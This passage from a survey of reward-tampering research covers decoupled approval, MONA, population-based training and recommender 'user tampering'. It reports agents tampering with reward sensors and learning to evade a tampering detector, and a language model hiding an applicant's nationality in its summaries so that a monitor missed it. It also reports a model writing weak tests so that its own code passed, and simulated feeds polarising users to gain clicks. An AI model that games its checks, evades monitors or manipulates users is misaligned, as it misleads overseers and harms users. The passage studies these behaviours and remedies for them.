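Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained neural networks in a simulated 3D room where tampering was possible. The agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could also unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The simulation stored the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change the stored value by pushing or carrying them. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

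An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 from apples. A comparison agent trained on the correct rewards, whatever the blocks showed, earned 14.8. It disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes although it had nothing to gain, so this figure gives a rough idea of how often tampering happens by accident.

They also tried detecting tampering and punishing it. They trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent that was not in its training data. But when they trained a new agent with the detector's penalty as part of its reward, the agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

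In decoupled approval, a supervisor scores how good an action would be in the long run, and the agent maximises this score for the current step only. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training then uses the score to update the policy only for the action the agent asked about.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for pushing a block, and that pushing the block adds 10 to whatever score the equipment records. If the agent always asks about the action it carries out, the recorded scores are 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so training favours pushing the block. Now suppose the agent asks about an action drawn separately from the one it carries out, and that it pushes the block half the time. This adds 5 on average to the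 recorded score for either action, giving 6 for the apple and 5 for the block. The apple's average score is 1 higher however often the agent pushes the block, so training makes pushing rarer.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from the detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
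| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Correct rewards supplied directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for the policy-gradient version, which adjusts action probabilities directly. In a Q-learning version, which estimates the value of each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

Approval and the one-step horizon produced most of the improvement, even without decoupling. Uesato and colleagues observed that agents with approval alone tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples but did not go looking for one. Decoupling prevented most of the remaining tampering.

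The method assumes that the supervisor's scores are accurate, even for actions the agent never carries out. In the experiment, the scores came from a network already trained on the correct rewards, a better supervisor than most tasks will have. The mathematical guarantee also requires tampering to raise the scores of all actions equally. Training would still favor an action that raised only its own score. Uesato and colleagues thought this assumption too strong for many real settings, though they suspected weaker ones might be enough.

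### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use approval and a one-step horizon without decoupling. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Rewards from later steps count for nothing. An agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. Training gives no credit for a step that merely prepares the way for tampering, unless the overseer mistakes it for useful work.

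In a causal influence diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the present action through later states to later rewards. MONA removes those later rewards from what the agent maximises, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. It still has one over the overseer's present approval, and therefore an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

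Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on sensor tampering in a gridworld, which was a four-by-four board in most experiments. The designers wanted the agent to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when a camera saw a box go in, or after 50 steps. By first pushing one box in front of the camera to block its view, the agent could then put both in the hole. The second box added 1 to the reward and the extra steps subtracted at most 0.5, so a far-sighted agent would get more reward by tampering whenever it had time.

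With MONA's one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent put one box in the hole and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it blocked the camera from more starting positions. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to tamper with the camera.

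In neural networks too, ordinary training led to blocking the camera and MONA did not. MONA also removed the behavior from a network that initially blocked the camera every time. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, longer horizons were safe because tampering took more steps. Outside a gridworld, designers will not usually know how many steps the shortest tampering plan takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

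MONA also assumes that the overseer predicts whether an action will help instead of waiting to see the result. Another experiment shows why this matters. A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on each one from its summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, which in this artificial data always matched the correct decision. Without nationality, the best possible average score was 0.4. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor failed to notice it. A model trained with MONA did not hide the nationality, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed model made from the summaries.

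MONA does not address cheating that takes a single step, such as an answer that flatters the person rating it. It also reduces performance, because an agent cannot learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a mistake. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, and designed it for future ones whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

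### Language models and the tests that score them

In another MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a small reward if the tests were correct, even if they were easy, and a much larger one if its code passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it had not written. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better.

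The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. This instruction may have affected what the model learned, so the experiment is better evidence that training can produce this behaviour than of how often it does. The Gray Swan results described earlier show that newer models still cheat on tests, some far more often than others.

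## Learners meant to ignore the future that still change their users

MONA and decoupled approval both rely on a one-step horizon to stop agents from preparing for later rewards. Krueger and colleagues showed that a one-step horizon inside the training algorithm does not always prevent such preparation. When they added a common procedure for choosing among several simple myopic learners, many of the learners began to give up reward now for an easier situation later, even though the reward was unchanged.

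### Two ways a system can shift its own data

Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples, normally assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A recommender in use breaks this assumption because the items it shows today affect who comes back tomorrow and what they click on. This is called auto-induced distributional shift, since the system itself causes the change in its data. A crash-prediction model that learned from summer data also faces a shift when the roads are snowy, but the weather causes that shift, not the model.

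The shift takes two forms. Let x stand for the user and y for what the user clicks on.

- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of users. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones, even if no reader changes their mind.
- *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the probability that a given user clicks on a given item. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which seeing a fake news story once made people more likely to believe it, and they presume that it also made people more interested in similar stories.

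*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates the same two forms with hospitals. A triage system may cause covariate shift by changing which patients arrive, while the same symptoms still point to the same illnesses. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital causes concept shift if staff act on its warnings, because patients with the same features then have better outcomes. This second change is desirable, as it is when a collision alarm prevents the collision it predicted.

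Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes later data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's usual goal as minimising a model's expected error on the data that its own use brings about. This goal gives the model an incentive to make the data easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues asked when training reveals that incentive to learners not meant to act on it.

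### Population-based training

The procedure they added is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed at DeepMind. Training a neural network requires choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Population-based training adjusts these settings while training is under way:

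1. Train many learners in parallel, each with its own weights and settings.
2. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, score every learner.
3. Overwrite each learner in the bottom fifth with a copy of a learner from the top fifth, including its weights.
4. Change the settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 1.2 or 0.8.
5. Resume training, and repeat from step 2.

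Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the scoring and copying of learners is the outer loop. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted the outer loop to select for the measure designers care about, because the inner loop often has to train on a substitute. They improved game-playing agents and translation models this way.

A myopic inner loop adjusts a learner's weights using only the reward for the current step. The outer loop ranks learners by score, regardless of how they achieved it. If a learner's earlier behaviour made its present situation easier, its score is higher, and the outer loop copies the weights that produced that behaviour. The outer loop can therefore favour long-term effects even though every learner is myopic. Many other tuning methods choose only a learner's settings, not its weights, so they have less direct control over what it does.

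### A bad guess that makes later guesses easier

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", a programmers' term for small checks of a single property. Both are simple enough that a learner should find any incentive its training reveals, so if it ignores the incentive, inability is unlikely to be the reason.

In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and guesses two numbers at every step. The first number is either exactly 0 or varies around 0 with variance σ², depending on a hidden state. The second varies around 0 with a variance of 1. The best guess for both numbers is therefore always 0. However, whenever the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 on the next step.

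The learner's loss is its squared error, summed over the two numbers. A learner that always guesses 0 has an average loss of σ² + 1 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the average loss on that number from 1 to about 1.25, but removes the loss on the first. This worse guess for the second number therefore gives a lower total loss in the long run whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, it cuts the average loss from 2 to about 1.25.

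The inner loop compares each guess with the learner's target at that step, so it pushes both guesses towards 0. Learners without an outer loop passed the test. Learners trained with population-based training and a large population often failed it, making the worse guess now and benefiting later.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the classic prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the reinforcement learning test, a learner plays this game against its own previous move, which it cannot observe. Its rewards are:

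| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current step, but it lowers the reward on the next step by 1, because that reward then comes from the upper row. Cooperating is better overall if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

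Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so a learner that is myopic in practice should defect, and one that mostly cooperates fails the test. The inner loop used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more probable when a high reward follows it. REINFORCE alone produced defectors, as intended. With population-based training added, learners often cooperated when the population was large and the interval short.

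Learners failed even when the interval was a single step and the outer loop used only one reward, so a longer horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step too, so its reward probably comes from the lower row of the table. If a learner cooperates at random with probability p, its average reward is −(1 − p)/2, which rises with p. Selecting learners by a single reward therefore favours those that cooperate often, while the inner loop pushes each learner towards defecting.

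They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate, with no inner loop and an interval of one step. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the last move in the game it took over was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −1/2. If one carries the example further, both defectors earn −1/2 on the third step while the three cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. After the fifth step, all five cooperate again.

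To check that a longer horizon can also have this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

These effects may be unlikely in ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the dilemma and found that cooperation needed a large population as well as a short interval between selections. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 in their reinforcement learning experiments and let at least a million steps pass between selections. That would give an inner loop as simple as the one in the dilemma plenty of time to train every learner to defect.

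A short interval can also favour short-sighted behaviour. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent selection makes population-based training greedy, so that it picks learners that improve quickly and discards those that would have done better later. The two findings are compatible. In the dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrives after one step, so a longer interval mainly gives the inner loop more time to undo the outer loop's work. An outer loop with a short interval would probably not favour learners whose changes to users took weeks to raise their reward.

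### Cooperation without an outer loop

One myopic algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed the dilemma even without an outer loop. With γ at zero, it estimates an action's value as the average reward that has immediately followed that action. It picks the action with the higher estimate on 90% of steps and picks at random on the other 10%.

If the previous move were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner's current move is usually the same as its last. It therefore mostly experiences defecting in the upper row of the table, where defecting earns −1/2, and cooperating in the lower row, where cooperating earns 0. The algorithm attributes this difference to the current action, although the previous one caused it.

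The two estimates can then stay close together. While the learner is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the learner starts to defect, which earns 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after that. The estimate then falls, and the learner goes back to cooperating.

In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot, the learner cooperated on about 80 to 90% of steps. Both estimates stayed near −0.07 in such runs. This fits the formula above, since an average reward of −(1 − p)/2 = −0.07 means the learner cooperates 86% of the time.

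The failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and started it in the cooperative state. Without this setup, the learner always ended up defecting. But once cooperation was established, it could persist even in runs of 50,000 steps.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* helps explain why these learners kept switching. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied environments that respond to the learner's own policy, and proved that a learner of this type can settle on a policy only if every action it chooses is the best one given that policy. A policy of always cooperating does not meet this condition, because the learner could earn 1/2 by defecting.

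Separate learners can show the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses two Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other and explore independently. Their estimates become correlated because each learner's reward depends on both learners' actions, and they cooperate most of the time. The effect disappears with algorithms that update the estimates for all actions at the same rate.

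### A simulated news recommender

The unit tests contain no users. Krueger and colleagues therefore also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. The simulation draws a user, choosing more loyal types more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, picks an article type for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests, and the network learns to predict such clicks better.
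4. That user type becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in the top article, which changes the mix of users.
5. The user type also becomes more interested in the topic of the top article, whatever it is.

Each of the 20 learners had its own copy of this readership, and the copies started out identical. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate networks over the least accurate. It did not change the learners' settings, so any effect came from the copying. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without, using matching random numbers.

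With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users changed faster, and so did users' interests, which also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single user type typically made up nearly the whole readership.

Greater accuracy would cause some of this drift by itself. A more accurate recommender shows users the topics they like more often, and in this simulation every showing strengthens the interest. So Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with population-based training caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that the outer loop revealed.

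A follow-up gives more direct evidence that the outer loop selected for changing people's interests. In their 2022 work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed how the outer loop scored recommenders. One version scored each recommender as though users still had their original interests, so making users easier to predict no longer improved a network's chance of being copied. Interests drifted less by the end of training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The mix of users changed as much as before, as the researchers intended, because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

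Much of the drift remained, however, and some occurred even when the recommender chose articles at random. In this simulation, removing the incentive removed the influence it had selected for but left substantial side effects.

The simulated users change substantially because Krueger and colleagues wrote the drift into the rules, as they stress. Users never tire of a topic, and no article puts them off one. The researchers call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality." The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop can increase the change in users, but not how much a real recommender changes them. The increase appeared only when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. In the main experiment, the rate for the mix was ten times the rate for interests, though the two are not directly comparable.

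### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. A learner that makes a sacrifice to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to another learner.

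Suppose one learner in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and all the others always defect. Without swapping, the cooperator earns 0 per step and the others earn −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator always enters a game where a defector has just moved, so it earns −1. The learner that takes over the cooperator's last game earns 1/2. The cooperator now has the lowest score, so the outer loop overwrites it.

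In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, swapping also prevented Q-learners from mostly cooperating, because a learner's current move no longer indicated which row of the table it faced.

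Swapping did not work in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Copies of the dilemma differ only in the last move, but the groups of users become less alike as different recommenders change them, so the best recommendation for one group may be a poor one for another.

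Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping could increase the drift in readers' interests. When they repeated the earlier experiment, swapping slowed the drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. But exposure to many different readerships eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further than they did without swapping. They also point out that a learner returns to each copy once it has been through all the others, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

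A company could not easily swap contexts, because it would have to keep moving users between separately trained recommenders, and users would carry the effects of each one to the next.

### Outer loops in use

Companies also run outer loops around their recommenders, usually with engineers choosing which version to keep. YouTube has automated part of this work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents, built on Google's Gemini language models, that propose and test changes to YouTube's ranking model. In the inner loop, the ranking model trains on a reward calculated from what users do within a session. In the outer loop, one agent ranks the candidate versions each day and picks some for live experiments, where measures of long-term user satisfaction take days or weeks to arrive. Several of the resulting changes are now part of the service.

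By design, this outer loop can favour effects that the inner reward leaves out. Wang and colleagues want better long-term satisfaction, and clicks within a session are a poor measure of it. But a version could also do well in the live experiments by changing what its users want. If each version serves the same users throughout its experiment, it benefits from any such change, whereas context swapping would pass that benefit to another version.

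Selection is weaker here than in the unit tests. First, YouTube's agents choose a model's design, training method and reward, but do not copy the weights of whichever model happened to change its users most. Second, trials are scarce. *RecHarness* (2026), which lists several other systems of this kind, reports that every change requires a costly and noisy trial and few succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training produced cooperation only when it had many learners to choose from and chose among them often.

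## A simulated news feed that learns to polarise its readers

The news recommenders that Krueger and colleagues simulated learned from one click at a time, so only an outer loop revealed the incentive to change users. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon needs no outer loop, because it credits later clicks to earlier recommendations. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) asked whether such a recommender would learn to change its users' opinions if that brought in more clicks, which they call user tampering. Their paper, first released in 2021, contains a causal model of a feed, two definitions and a small simulation of political news.

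### Opinions that the feed cannot observe

Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. The feed has shown both the same three articles about student politics, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The feed next recommends an article about federal politics. Its records for the two students are identical, so it predicts the same response from both, but Alice is more likely to click.

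In most recommenders that use reinforcement learning, the state is a record of recent behaviour, such as a user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. If only that record mattered, two users with the same record would be equally likely to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's opinions, a word they use loosely to include beliefs, interests and preferences. The feed cannot observe these opinions, but they affect what the user does next.

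In a causal influence diagram, the new variable creates a second route from a recommendation to reward:

- recommendation → record of clicks → reward
- recommendation → opinions → later record of clicks → later reward

Designers want the feed to use the upper route, on which it shows an item that suits the user and the user clicks. On the lower route, the item changes the user's opinions, which affects how often they click on later items. As with the cleaning robot and its camera, the lower route makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one.

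### When tampering is learnable and when a feed exploits it

According to the first definition, user tampering is *learnable* if the feed can raise its expected reward by changing a user's opinions. A feed may meet this condition and still never learn to tamper.

The second definition concerns what the feed has learned. A feed *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change opinions.

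This is a more precise version of the comparison the forum commenter reallyeli proposed to separate Russell's explanation from the simpler one, that feeds show extreme content because people click on it now. In the earlier worked example, the far-sighted feed exploits user tampering when it gives up clicks to turn moderates extreme, as Russell claims real feeds do. The feed does not exploit user tampering in the version where moderates already click more on provocative items than on matched ones.

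The definition also covers welcome influence, such as the Taipei tutor's, if a student's knowledge counts as part of their opinions. It is hard to apply to a platform in use, because nobody can retrain a feed on real people whose opinions never change. Training also involves chance, so two runs in the same world may produce slightly different feeds, which makes a single difference weak evidence.

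### Thirty recommendations

In the simulation, the feed makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts about 97% as much as the first. Each simulated user starts with three click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
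|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way. The simulation caps these probabilities at 0.75, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for users to click on everything from their own side. Centrist users don't change, whatever the feed shows them.

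Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is 1.1. A feed that had identified its user as strong left and showed only left-wing items would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it showed seven right-wing items first, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing items would reach the cap, and the feed would average 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks. A much weaker effect would also be enough. Showing a single right-wing item first loses 0.3 of a click on average but makes clicks more likely on the 29 remaining recommendations, so it raises the expected total if the factor is above about 1.026.

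The feed's state records only how many items it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, so it does not include the user's type. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, and drew one of the five users at random for each training episode. Industrial systems mostly use deep Q-learning, where a neural network produces the estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided it because it might settle on a good, harmless policy even when tampering would bring more reward. They note that the tabular version provably converges towards the best policy. However, that proof requires the state to contain everything that affects what happens next, and this state omits the user's opinions.

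They then ran the trained feed for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users it usually went through three phases:

1. In the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing items, and the user's responses indicated their leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing items, which got few clicks but made the user more likely to click on left-wing ones.
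3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing items and collected the extra clicks.

The feed did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not simply learned to push everyone to the left. It could not change centrists, and mostly showed them what they already liked. The three phases also appeared with four types of user not in the training population, including one who clicked on half of left-wing items and 5% of the others.

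Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude from this pattern that the feed exploits user tampering. They do not report training a second feed on users with unchangeable opinions, a comparison their definition requires. But the simulation is simple enough that their conclusion is still safe. Once the feed has identified a user as left-leaning, right-wing items get fewer clicks than left-wing ones, so the only advantage of showing them is their effect on the user.

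Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the trained feed's reward with that of two simpler recommenders. One always chose sources at random, and could never do well because even a fully polarised strong left user would click on fewer than a third of its items. The other chose at random for the first ten items, then always used the source with the highest click rate so far, and earned about as much as the trained feed. They find this worrying because training led to the polarising policy each time they repeated it, even though a policy not aimed at polarising anyone would have served the operator about as well.

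However, the second recommender also polarised users by accident. About three of its ten random items came from the opposing side, which, at a factor of 1.1, would raise a strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.4 to about 0.55. So its score doesn't show how well a feed could do without polarising anyone.

Polarisation in this simulation was a means of getting clicks. In a master's thesis inspired by the simulation, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) considered operators whose goal is to change opinions. He built a more detailed simulated population and rewarded some agents for polarising users and others for depolarising them. He wrote that the thesis was not meant to prove that such manipulation was happening, or even that it was possible with the technology of the time.

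### Why most remedies for reward tampering fail

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as transition tampering rather than reward tampering. Although users decide which recommendations earn a reward, the reward function is the rule that a click earns 1, and the feed never alters that rule. It alters the probability that a recommendation leads to a click. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, such probabilities belong to the transition function, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another after each action. Protecting the equipment that records clicks would not prevent user tampering, because the polarised user really does click and the feed records the clicks correctly.

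Most of the remedies that Everitt and colleagues proposed for reward-function tampering rely on an intended reward function that the agent cannot change. The cleaning robot meets this condition, because it can corrupt the program that scores its photographs but cannot change what its owner means by a clean floor. A news feed does not, because it can change its users' opinions. Three of the four remedies that Kasirzadeh and Evans consider also require that the hidden quantity, here the user's opinions, has no effect on the next state. But opinions affect clicks, which are part of the state, and if designers removed clicks from the state, the feed could not learn which recommendations work.

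The fourth remedy is to build a model of the user's preferences at the start, freeze it, and reward the feed for the clicks the model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The feed then can't raise its reward by changing the user. However, the model has to be detailed, and it goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed would still see little about politics. Updating the model from the user's clicks would solve this problem but restore the incentive to change the user, unless designers could tell which changes the feed had caused.

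Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, each representing one group with an interest in the feed, such as users, creators or society at large. Only the model representing users would not use reinforcement learning. This may not be enough, since a far-sighted model representing creators could also get more reward if users clicked more.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues offer a more general version of the frozen model. They call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberately influencing it, and they give political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective credits an action for its effect on reward, except for any effect that passes through the delicate part.

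For the political feed, this could work as follows:

1. The designers choose a default policy they trust, such as showing items at random.
2. They estimate how the user's opinions would develop under that policy.
3. For each item the feed could show now, they calculate how many clicks would follow if the user's opinions developed in that way whatever the feed showed.
4. Training favours the item with the highest total.

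A right-wing item shown to a strong left user is then worth 0.1 of a click now and doesn't raise the value of later left-wing items. A left-wing item is worth 0.4 of a click, so the feed shows that instead.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 and the long path is worth 1, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it evaluates each plan as though the person would stay where they are. But if the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. A feed could likewise respond to a user who had become interested in politics independently of the feed, if it could detect the change.

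Designers can estimate the natural course of opinions by simulating the default policy, by assuming a rule for how opinions usually develop, or by assuming that they stay the same. The frozen model is an example of the last approach. When Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, simulating the default policy reduced drift in users' interests slightly more than the others. None of them added more than 15% to the training time.

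Those calculations were easy because the researchers knew the simulated users' interests and the rules by which they changed. With real people, designers would need a causal model of how recommendations affect opinions and how opinions affect clicks, and they would have to measure opinions at least partly. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot measure the quantity they need, because it combines what a user would do after seeing an item with the opinions they would have had without seeing it. No user is in both situations, so the estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Farquhar and colleagues add that deciding which parts of a person count as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

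A path-specific objective would suit the feed that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained, because that feed's polarising recommendations lose clicks at first. The objective would do little in a case that Farquhar and colleagues describe, where the content that most interests a user happens to radicalise them, because a feed that ignored its effect on opinions would still recommend that content.

### Does opposing content polarise people?

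The simulated feed polarises users by showing them the other side's content. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule mainly on *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), though they stress that they simplified it heavily. Bail and colleagues surveyed 1,652 American Twitter users who identified as Republicans or Democrats, and offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing side.

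Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate for those who read the messages most attentively was 0.60 points, but only 53 people were in that group. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues warned against assuming that opposing views polarise people in all settings, and could not identify what caused the effect.

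The simulation differs from this result in several ways. It applies the same rule to both sides, and it changes how often users click, whereas the experiment measured opinions about policy. The simulated feed also polarises a user within about a quarter of its 30 recommendations. The real accounts sent about 720 messages in a month, so even the largest estimate comes to less than a thousandth of a point per message.

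Later experiments mostly fail to find that opposing content polarises people, and some find the reverse. In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News and assigned some of them to watch CNN. The sample was about 800 people, 92% of them Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Broockman and Kalla (2025) report in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* that the viewers assigned to CNN learned from the coverage and became more moderate in their attitudes, whereas the 2018 result would suggest that they would become more conservative.

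Other researchers have measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. One of its five alternative rankings added posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings. This ranking reduced affective polarisation, though the average effect across all five was only 0.03 standard deviations.

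Tone may explain part of the disagreement. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds on X. This changed affective polarisation by about 2 points out of 100. Disagreement without hostility seems to do less. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties. A civil chatbot from the other party that disagreed with participants did not harden their positions, or make them colder towards that party than participants who had talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own. However, the conversations were short, and most of the effects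 the researchers found had gone a month later.

The simulated feed raises its reward because users click more on their own side's content after seeing the other side's. One large experiment found a similar pattern, with no measurable change in opinion. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the share of content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for three months. The users engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, perhaps because such posts had become scarcer. But their total engagement with like-minded posts fell, so a feed would not have gained clicks on such posts this way.

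Nyhan and colleagues found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. This is weaker evidence against the 2018 result than it looks. The change added only a little content from the opposing side, and the 2018 study's most cautious estimate of the effect on Republicans, 0.11 standard deviations, is just too small for the experiment to rule out.

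Opposing content may well push some people away and draw others closer. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), a mathematical study of how opinions spread, shows that exposure to the other side reduces division when people move towards the views they see and can increase it when they move away. The experiments give little support to a rule that makes every left-wing and right-wing user move away within a few posts.

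The feed's strategy depends on that rule. If opposing items made users less likely to click on their own side's content, showing them would reduce clicks both immediately and later, and would serve no purpose once the feed had identified a user's leaning. The learning result is more general. Q-learning found a way to get more clicks even though it began with several recommendations users seldom clicked on, and it could do the same with any other effect on users that gained more clicks than it lost within the horizon. Feeds may have such effects in other ways. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports that switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, though this does not show that the algorithm chose posts in order to change them.

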